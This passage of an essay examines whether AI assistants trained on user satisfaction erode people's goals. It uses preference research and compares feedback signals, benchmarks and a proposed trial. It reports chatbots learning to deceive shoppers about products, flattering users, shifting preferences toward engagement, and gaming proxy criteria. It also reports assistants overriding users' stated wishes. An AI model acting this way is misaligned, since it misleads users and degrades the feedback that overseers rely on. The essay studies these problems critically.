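A company also has to decide how its assistant will treat people who haven't asked for anything in particular. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this point with the example of a cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter and the manager has to put something there. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out and criticizes their argument. Similarly, when the learner types *soy aburrido* with no instructions, the assistant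 has to praise it, correct it or do some of each. The learner hasn't chosen among these, so the company can't decide by respecting the learner's choice.

### Two bets in Las Vegas

If customers take whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front, they may have no real preference between the two. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found something similar in a Las Vegas casino, in an experiment that Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). They offered gamblers two bets, using chips worth 25 cents.

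| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Each bet gains the player nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

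Slovic explains this by how people arrive at an answer. When they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, but when they choose, they focus more on the odds. Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversal and mostly failed, though two teams managed it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In another experiment, which didn't involve gambling, people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. *The construction of preference* (2006), a book on this research, asks in what sense people have preferences if the order of those preferences depends on how we ask.

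The way users are asked may shape their stated goals as well as their ratings, which makes it hard to treat ratings as noise and stated goals as the truth. The learner may click thumbs-up for praise because the button invites a quick reaction. But they may also have written "I want to talk to my partner's mother" because the assistant asked for a goal and this one reflected well on them, much as choosing cleaner air reflects better on someone than choosing a computer.

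If people construct their preferences while answering, a rating is no more a record of what they wanted all along than a stated goal is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives such construction as one of several reasons to doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value.

This evidence doesn't show that people have no lasting aims. None of the gamblers was indifferent to losing money. Simon (2008) also found that when people's preferences shift while they make a decision, the shift soon fades. It had gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, so people evidently have preferences that outlast the moment of choosing. This suggests that one evening's thumbs-up is unlikely to have a lasting effect, but a learner who makes the same small decision every evening for a year may never go a week without it, so the shift may not get time to fade.

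### SuperReasoner goes to lunch

One way to defend the idea of settled ends is to define them as what a person would choose if they thought clearly. Economists have tried this approach, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. OpenAI's Model Spec and the test of reflective endorsement take a similar approach, so the objection to purification applies to them too.

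Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not determine how he weighs health against enjoyment. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is in front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. So there may be no answer to what Joe really wants. They argue that people who insist there must be one are picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty human being, and psychologists have found no such agent.

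Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. It then doesn't need an inner agent or an account of how an ideal reasoner would arrive at those attitudes. That may make the idea coherent, but it won't always pick out one answer, because a learner who loves Spanish and practises has attitudes that fit together, and so does one who loves the app and doesn't practise.

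Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Poor service from an assistant is often just as easy to identify. *Soy aburrido* means "I'm boring" however the learner feels about it, and a traveller either has a ticket or doesn't. The objection therefore barely weakens the claim that assistants can satisfy people while serving them badly.

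Erosion is more like the choice between cake and fruit. Facts about verbs can't settle whether a learner's evenings are better spent on Spanish, so an appeal to what an ideally thoughtful learner would want is weakest where the claim of erosion depends on it. It is safer to rely on what the actual learner says when shown what has happened.

### Vampires and vegetarians

Even if the learner's end was clear in January, it might not be worth keeping until December. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you try. You can't compare the two lives in advance because you don't know what a vampire's life is like. Your friends' advice is also suspect, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

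The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that some experiences can change a person's core preferences and life goals. Paul thinks some real decisions involve such experiences, including whether to have a first child and whether a deaf person should get a cochlear implant. Paul advises people facing these decisions to decide whether they want to find out who they would become.

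If she is right, neither the earlier self nor the later one is a reliable judge. Someone who values their free evenings might reject parenthood and be wrong about how they would feel as a parent. But the later self's approval is weak evidence that the change was good, since every vampire approves of being a vampire.

Learning Spanish is closer to Paul's examples, such as becoming a vampire, than using a translation app is. The learner can try the app for a week, knows fairly well what it is like, and can stop. But a learner who has never made their partner's mother laugh in her own language may not know what that would be like, and so can't fully weigh what they are giving up. The same is true of the learner who gave up Spanish for the cello, but that learner at least faced a choice, as Paul's advice requires. The learner whose interest faded over a year of easy translation never did, and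 we can see that difference without deciding whether the earlier or later self was right.

An assistant that knows its user has to take some position on this. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personal adviser can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values they profess now. The first risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, and the second risks accepting every excuse.

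Suppose someone has told their adviser that they want to be a strict vegetarian. A host then offers them meat, the adviser mentions the goal, and they reply that being vegetarian isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood them from the start, they have changed, or they still hold the value but are disowning it to feel better about giving in to temptation. "I never believed that" suggests the first and "I no longer believe that" suggests the second, but a person making excuses could say either.

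Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together about whether the user's values have changed. The adviser asks what changed and explains why it has doubts. It expects a fuller explanation of a sudden and puzzling change than of a small one with an obvious cause. Users don't have to defend the new value, only the claim that they now hold it. The adviser can't forbid anything, and if the matter stays unclear, it keeps its existing view of the user and waits.

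This would work well for a learner who announces at ten at night, after a bad lesson, that Spanish is pointless. The assistant could ask whether the problem is Spanish or the bad evening. It would also work for the learner who explains about the cello, because the drills would stop. But when a user's ends erode slowly, the user announces nothing for the adviser to question. Lang recognizes that values can shift gradually until some event makes a person notice, and that people may believe a machine's false account of who they are and then come to fit it. Nobody has tried the proposed design on users. If a company trained such an adviser on ratings, the training would probably favour accepting the learner's excuse.

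### Wanting to want

We don't need to imagine an ideal reasoner to say that the learner really wants to practise. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), points out that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a drug is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, he calls this a second-order volition.

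Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, both of whom always give in. One hates the addiction and wishes the desire to stay clean would win. The other is what he calls a wanton, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which that is. They take the same drug equally often, so a record of their behaviour would not distinguish them.

When tired, the learner wants to use the translator but also wants to practise, and wants the desire to practise to prevail. If they tap "translate" anyway, that is displacement. Both desires belong to the real learner, who could describe them that same evening. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, because an assistant that encourages practice supports one of the learner's own desires over another. The people who paid to have social media blocked on their phones wanted that kind of help. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a similar example in August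 2025, when he wrote that it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

Frankfurt's account is less help with erosion. After a year the learner might no longer mind which desire wins, and so become a wanton about Spanish, or they might want the translator wholeheartedly. Nothing in the account makes either change one for the worse. Second-order desires can also have poor origins, as when a learner wants to want to learn Spanish only because a brother-in-law made fun of their accent. So we also have to ask how people came to have their desires.

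### How the change came about

If preferences are partly constructed, we can judge how well someone constructed them. Slovic writes that in difficult decisions, "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". He quotes a proposal that designers of environmental surveys should work as architects, helping respondents build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view of medical consent, that a doctor who explains the options helps to form the patient's preference and so should do it consciously and without dominating the patient.

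We can draw three reasonable standards from this. The person should know what matters to a decision, be free from pressure, and be able to revise the decision later.

| | The learner who chose the cello | The learner whose interest faded |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knew how rarely the family visits and what the app can do | Never considered that easy translation might weaken the wish to learn |
| Unpressured | Talked with the partner, who has a stake but isn't selling anything | Got a fresh offer to translate every evening from a product that its maker had tuned to please |
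| Open to revision | Can go back to Spanish, and knows what they gave up and why | Can go back too, but has no occasion to think of it |

These standards distinguish the two learners without anyone having to decide whether Spanish is better than the cello, but they don't prove that the second learner's new attitude is wrong. Plenty of people have come to love a language because an app's nagging got them started, and their love of it still counts. No conversation is free of influence, and the partner's wishes surely affected the talk about the cello. A poor process is only a reason to let someone reconsider what they now want.

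An assistant can consult what users have said they want instead of guessing at a hidden self. For example, it can remind the learner that they wrote "I want to talk to my partner's mother", a commitment the learner made and can cancel, as the cellist did. But many users never make such statements, and some statements go out of date or are little more than a polite answer to an assistant's question. How to ask for them without suggesting the answer is a separate problem. Still, even a statement that the learner partly made up on the spot can matter to them afterwards, just as people who propose marriage on impulse may still mean to keep their word.

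### If people work out their ends by talking

These objections rule out the version of the thesis in which users arrive with a fixed set of true ends and a pleasing assistant draws them away. Users may never have had ends that definite, so we can't measure how far they have moved from them.

A more modest version still holds, and the research on constructed preferences makes it more worrying. If we work out our ends partly by talking, whoever we talk to helps shape them, so an assistant that flatters us could change our ends as well as misread them. Suppose the learner asks one bad evening whether Spanish is worth the trouble. An assistant that its maker has trained and selected for being liked will lean towards the answer that tired people like, and it will do so with everyone who asks. A friend might do that too, but the learner has other friends who don't all lean the same way.

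On this version, an assistant erodes an end when it weakens a commitment the user actually made, in a way the user didn't know about or agree to, and the user doesn't stand by the change after seeing the earlier commitment and how it faded. The user is the judge, and the company's job is to keep the evidence available without arguing for either answer. This doesn't require knowing what a perfect reasoner would want.

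This version misses some cases that should trouble us. A teenager who has had a translation app since childhood may never form the wish to learn a language, and so has no commitment to lose, even though the assistant may have influenced them more than it influenced the learner. This version also requires us to accept some answers we may distrust. Suppose the learner reads the old message about the partner's mother, understands how the year went, and says they are happier with the app. A year of easy translation may have helped produce that answer, just as the bite makes a new vampire glad to be one. We would still have to call it a change of mind, because otherwise we would be letting somebody else decide what the learner wants.

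## Which signals come closer to what users endorse on reflection?

To judge whether their ends have eroded, users need a record of what those ends were and a way to compare it with what they want now, and a thumbs-up provides neither. Researchers have proposed many other signals, and several would probably serve the Spanish learner better. But a company or its assistant could game all of them to some degree, and few have been properly tested.

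### Goals in the user's own words

The simplest method is to ask people, before they start, what they are trying to do. A language learner, for example, might type "I want to talk to my partner's mother", and the company can later check its assistant's replies against that goal. Writing the goal takes about a minute, and a flattering reply can't influence a goal the learner wrote before seeing it.

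It matters whether users write their goals themselves. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on the past year using the same guided questions. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific, measurable and tied to a date. But people felt less ownership of these goals, considered them less important and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those given the model's goals.

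Chi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's sense of ownership. They didn't randomly vary ownership, though, so something else about the model's goals, such as how much effort they demanded, may have contributed. Still, a company that wants to know what users care about should probably have its assistant ask users for a goal and keep their wording, because a tidied version may predict their later behavior less accurately.

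A company also needs to know whether its assistant supports a user's goal when the user is tired. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a test for this called GoalPref-Bench. Each of its 250 scenarios, which GPT-4o wrote in detail, sets a user's long-term goal against something the user would strongly prefer now and specifies which of the two is the genuine objective. The test can therefore show whether an assistant supports a known goal, but not whether it can work out which of two wishes a real person would endorse on reflection.

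Stated goals also go out of date, as the cellist's did, so the assistant has to invite users to revise them. And if a company rewarded its assistant for every goal users completed, the assistant might learn to suggest easy ones.

### Asking again a month later

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users about regret and progress days or weeks after a conversation. They would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and would use them for training only after researchers had validated the questions.

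Delaying the rating could change the result, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 learners try to say they are bored but type *soy aburrido*, which means "I am boring." The assistant praises the sentence for 100 of them and corrects it for the other 100. That evening, the learners rate the praise 8 out of 10 on average and the correction 6. Over the next month, 70 learners in each group try to tell a Spanish speaker that they are bored. Those who were praised discover their mistake and lower their rating to 3. Those who were corrected say what they mean and raise their rating to 8. The other 30 in each group haven't needed the phrase and would rate the answer as before.

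If everyone replied to the survey, the correction would now be well ahead, but many people don't. Suppose most of the 70 embarrassed learners have deleted the app, so only 7 reply. Of the 70 who used the right verb, 14 reply, because the rest are busy talking to people. In each group, 24 of the remaining 30 reply, since they still open the app most evenings.

| Average rating out of 10 | Praise | Correction |
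|---|---|---|
| That evening | 8 | 6 |
| A month later, if everyone replied | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| A month later, among those who reply | 6.9 | 6.7 |

Praise is narrowly ahead again, because most of the learners who found out which answer was better didn't reply. Nonresponse is a realistic worry, since hardly any patients answered one of the surveys about opioid prescribing. A company would probably learn more by paying a few hundred randomly chosen users to reply than from a much larger number who happened to reply.

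Memory is another problem, because someone who has had fifty conversations in a month may not remember the one they are rating. People also remember experiences selectively. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported that patients' memories of how painful a colonoscopy had been depended mainly on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it took. An assistant trained on what people remember might learn to end conversations well and change little else.

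Late ratings can also favour whatever people ended up doing. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A learner who has used the translator for a month may approve of it partly because they chose it.

The hardest case is a learner who no longer cares about Spanish. False praise has done this learner no harm, so they might still give it an 8. A company could reduce this problem by showing learners the goal they wrote on the first evening and asking for two ratings, one based on that goal and one based on what they want now. A large gap between the two wouldn't prove erosion, but the company would know which learners to ask about it.

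Regret is more convincing when people act on it, for example by returning a purchase or taking back a message. But people can regret a choice only if they know another would have been better, so the 30 learners who never used the phrase have nothing to regret yet.

### Showing people the consequences first

Waiting a month is slow, and it would be wrong to give people bad advice just to find out whether they regret taking it. *RLHS*, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulates the consequences instead.

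In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but the shopper can't. In ordinary training on feedback, the shopper judges the chatbot right after deciding what to buy. In the new method, a language model simulates what happens next, so the shopper learns whether the television has 8K resolution before giving feedback. A large language model played the shoppers during training and supplied about 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

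The delay helps because an immediate rating depends on a forecast. Let $U$ be how well things turn out for the shopper and $b$ be what the shopper believes after the conversation. The two kinds of rating then estimate different averages:

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{b}[U],\qquad \text{after the simulation: } \mathbb{E}_{w}[U],$$

where $w$ is the simulator's picture of the world. The chatbot can raise the first by making $b$ rosier, for instance by saying that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. It can't raise the second that way, because $w$ doesn't depend on anything it told the shopper. This is true even if the simulator makes mistakes.

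Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to one of two chatbots that differed only in their training feedback. People rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy something. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
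| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on first ratings would have seen almost no difference. Higher first ratings went with better decisions for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate feedback. Training on immediate feedback seems to have removed much of the information that first ratings carried about decision quality, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

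The shop was imaginary, though, and the chatbots gave prewritten replies. A simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but predicting how a year of Spanish lessons will go would be hard. A chatbot might also learn to hide any faults the simulator leaves out.

The theory behind the method assumes that the shopper's preferences are fixed, so it addresses mistaken ratings but not eroded ends. A simulator could show the learner a future in which they happily use the translator and no longer think about Spanish, but the learner would still have to decide whether that future was good.

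### Results and return visits

For some goals, a company can measure the result. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, tests taken without the assistant revealed harm that had not shown up in practice scores or students' own impressions. But results come late, and hundreds of replies may have contributed to a single result, such as a good conversation at lunch, so it is hard to tell which replies to reward.

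Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on long-term results, ordered from least to most resources required. The first is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is to train a model to predict how things will turn out from part of a conversation. The third is to wait for the outcomes and compare whole series of conversations. The first two rely on proxies, so researchers would have to check them against real outcomes from time to time. Otherwise, the assistant might learn to mention the other person's perspective in every reply without helping the user make peace with that person.

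Measuring results can also be intrusive. To find out whether the learner apologized for missing the birthday lunch, a company has to ask or watch. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and would collect as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. Even a perfect test of Spanish can't show whether the learner still wants to speak it.

Long-term retention is much easier to measure. It also seems to reflect more thought than a thumbs-up, since someone who renews after a year has had time to consider the decision. But like return visits, it can occur either because users find the assistant valuable or because they depend on it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that an assistant optimized for engagement can gradually shift users' preferences towards whatever it can satisfy most easily, and that no single exchange would reveal this.

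To separate value from dependence, the company could give randomly chosen volunteers a month off from the assistant, then see what they can do without it and whether they want it back. A learner who speaks well during the break and returns for harder lessons has benefited. If someone can't write to the family without the assistant, they may be dependent on it, though they might endorse that dependence, as most people do with GPS. Offering optional time limits, as the experiment on phone use did, would also help identify people who return more often than they would like.

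### Asking people for their reasons

None of these signals shows why a user likes an answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find out by interviewing 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. They asked how ChatGPT should respond to contentious requests, such as one from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion.

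A chatbot running GPT-4 conducted the interviews. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what that person looks for when choosing. The learner's card might mention moments when the family laughs together without anybody checking a phone, which is far more informative than "family" or "Spanish".

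Participants next read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. They combined the votes into a "moral graph" of 85 values and ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages.

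The process took about 15 minutes per person, and 89.1% felt it represented them well. Women who had considered an abortion most often gave a value called "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is some evidence that the method can pick up experience only a minority has.

The definition of wisdom also suggests asking people whose ends have changed to explain the change. The learner who chose the cello could say that Spanish had mattered as a way to be close to the family, and that they are close without it. The learner whose interest faded might have no such explanation, but a language model could invent a good one for them. The study has a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing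 story might sway the votes. The resulting graph also shows what 500 strangers find wise, which can't replace asking the learner, and the researchers had no results yet from a model trained on it.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose many authors include all three, makes a broader case for what it calls thick models of value. A ranking of preferences records that someone chose honesty over tact, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. A thick model would represent such reasons and the links between values. An assistant using one might work out that someone asking for help with their health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The paper suggests that this structure could also help distinguish a considered change of values from drift or manipulation. However, it describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and a designer who chose the wrong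 structure could systematically misread people.

OpenAI tested a simpler method in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of up to 20 invented requests, participants ranked four answers, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

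To check the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, most of them from the first study, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed more often with the combined ranking of everyone who had judged a request, matching its order for about three quarters of the pairs. Because people disagree, no shared set of criteria could predict every person's choice.

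Written criteria are easier to inspect than a preference model. If raters of *soy aburrido* replies wrote "sounds friendly" and "gives the right verb", the company could see which reason accounted for its scores. But the participants gave their reasons after ranking the answers, and may have been justifying a quick reaction. An assistant can also learn to meet criteria mechanically. The criteria for a parent who wanted to talk to a child about being gay included expressing unconditional love and offering at least three ways to start the conversation, and a model could add both to every answer whether or not they suited the family. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score isn't always better.

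### Limits on influence

Users could also say how far they are willing to let an assistant change them. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a mathematical form for such a limit, which it calls bounded influence. It compares people's expected preferences at time $t$ under the assistant's way of behaving, $\pi$, with what they would have been under some baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

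Here $\theta_t$ stands for the preferences and $d$ measures the distance between them. The rule limits both $\Delta_t$ at each step and its total over time, so an assistant can't get around the rule by making a large change in many small steps.

Suppose that in January learners rate the importance of speaking Spanish at 9 out of 10. By June the average is 4 among those using an assistant and 7 among similar learners without one. By this measure the assistant's influence is 3 points, not 5, because the rating would have fallen 2 points anyway. But the paper notes that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. If learners with a tutor had stayed at 9, the assistant's influence would be 5 points.

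The paper is theoretical, and it proposes limits rather than collecting them from users. An assistant could easily ask for them, and a learner might write, "remind me about Spanish once a week, but don't try to talk me into it or out of it". A strict limit on change would rule out welcome influence, such as a teacher getting pupils to love poetry. A company can't calculate $\Delta_t$ from its chat logs alone, because it also needs to know how people would have changed without the assistant.

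### Do assistants support users' agency?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants directly for six behaviours that should leave users in charge of their own lives. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the assistants' replies, starting at ten points and deducting for specific faults.

| Behaviour | Average score across 25 models |
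|---|---|
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The learning test is the closest to the Spanish learner's situation. A user, usually a student, asks for guidance and says not to give the answer. A typical reply explained the method in detail and then gave the answer anyway, ignoring the goal the user had just stated. In the test of unusual values, the user cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to give up money or some other ordinary benefit for it. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on this test, because they tended to steer people back towards the ordinary benefit.

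All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, which includes not agreeing to be someone's partner, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people score a sample of replies. These people's scores agreed with one another less than o3's scores agreed with their average, which suggests that the concept of agency is disputed. The researchers warn developers not to treat the models' scores as targets.

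The latest scores come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October. It covers agency as well as learning, health, relationships and other areas. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten leading models, and another model judged the results on 809 measures. The assistants showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. In 83.3% of the cases that expert reviewers checked, a majority of them agreed with the automated judge.

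The simulated users were designed to pressure the assistants, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also didn't measure any effect on a person. Their criteria apply the same standard to everyone. For example, they count doing a student's task without teaching anything as harmful, which suits a learner who wants to speak Spanish but not one who, on reflection, only wants a translation.

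### How the signals compare

No single signal is good enough, but some compensate for the weaknesses of others. For the Spanish learner, a sensible combination would be a goal in their own words, a conversation test after a few months, and a later rating, given after they reread the goal. The test would reveal bad teaching the learner hadn't noticed, and the goal and later rating would reveal whether they still wanted to be taught.

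| Signal | Evidence so far | Cost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated beforehand | People acted more on goals they wrote themselves | A minute, plus revisions | Goes out of date, or the assistant suggests easy goals |
| Rating or regret weeks later | Mostly argument | Follow-up and payment | Few replies, poor memory, changed ends |
| Rating after simulated consequences | Regret of 23% instead of 64% in an imaginary shop | A good simulator | Omits some consequences and assumes fixed wants |
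| Measured outcome | Reveals poor teaching that students miss | Slow and sometimes intrusive | Teaching to the test |
| Long-term retention | Ambiguous by itself | Very low | Counts dependence as success |
| Moral graph | 89.1% of 500 people felt well represented | 15 minutes each | Persuasive stories, and other people's values |
| Thick models of value | Mostly theoretical | Expert design | A wrong theory of what values are |
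| Crowd-written criteria | Predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time | About 1,000 participants | Answers that meet the criteria mechanically |
| Limits on influence | Theory only | A comparison group | Blocks welcome change |
| Agency tests | Desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests, harm avoided in 53.1% | Low, once automated | Simulated users and one standard for everyone |

### A trial that could detect erosion

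To find out whether training on satisfaction erodes people's ends, researchers would need to compare assistants that differ only in their training signal. Liang and colleagues compared two such chatbots, but each person used one for a single imaginary shopping trip. A trial that tested for erosion would have to last many months.

The researchers would make three copies of one model and train the first on thumbs ratings given the same evening, the second on ratings given a month later with the user's original goal on the screen, and the third on factual accuracy alone. Each copy would get the same amount of training and end up about equally far from the starting model. All three would have the same instructions, memory and price. A fourth group of people would get no assistant, to show how often people lose interest without one.

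The participants would be adults who had recently started something they cared about, such as a language, an instrument or running. Before random assignment, they would write down their ends without help from an AI, explain why each one mattered and rate its importance against the rest of their lives. They would then use their assigned assistant for six months. Interviewers who didn't know which assistant each participant had would repeat the questions every two months during that period, and again six and twelve months after use ended. Because regular questions might help people hold on to an end, a randomly chosen half would skip the interviews during the six months of use.

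The researchers would also record how people spent their time and test what they could do unaided. In the last interview, every participant would read what they had written at the start and see a plain summary of how they had spent the months since. They would say whether their end had changed and, if so, what they thought had caused the change and whether they stood by it. Every group would get the same script, which would not suggest that the assistant was to blame.

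| Result in the group with the thumbs-trained assistant, compared with the accuracy group | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Higher ratings but worse unaided Spanish | Poor service |
| The same stated end, but more time on an easier substitute | Displacement |
| More people whose end weakened and who don't stand by the change | Erosion |
| More people whose end weakened and who stand by the change | Influence on users' ends, but not erosion |

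The last row matters even though it isn't erosion. If many more people happily gave up an end in one randomly assigned group than in another, the training signal must have contributed, whatever reasons they gave. But if all three assistants weakened people's ends by the same amount compared with having no assistant, the likely cause would be convenience, not training on approval.

People who lose interest in Spanish are also likely to lose interest in a study about it. The researchers would therefore have to pay participants for every interview, whether or not they still used the assistant, and count each participant in the group they first joined.

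The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of people in the accuracy group and 8% in the thumbs group lost an end in a way they didn't endorse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,060 people per group at the final interview. If a quarter dropped out, they would have to start with about 1,400 per group, more than the three-week trial of agreeable assistants had in all four groups combined. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, they would need about 8,200 per group at the end.
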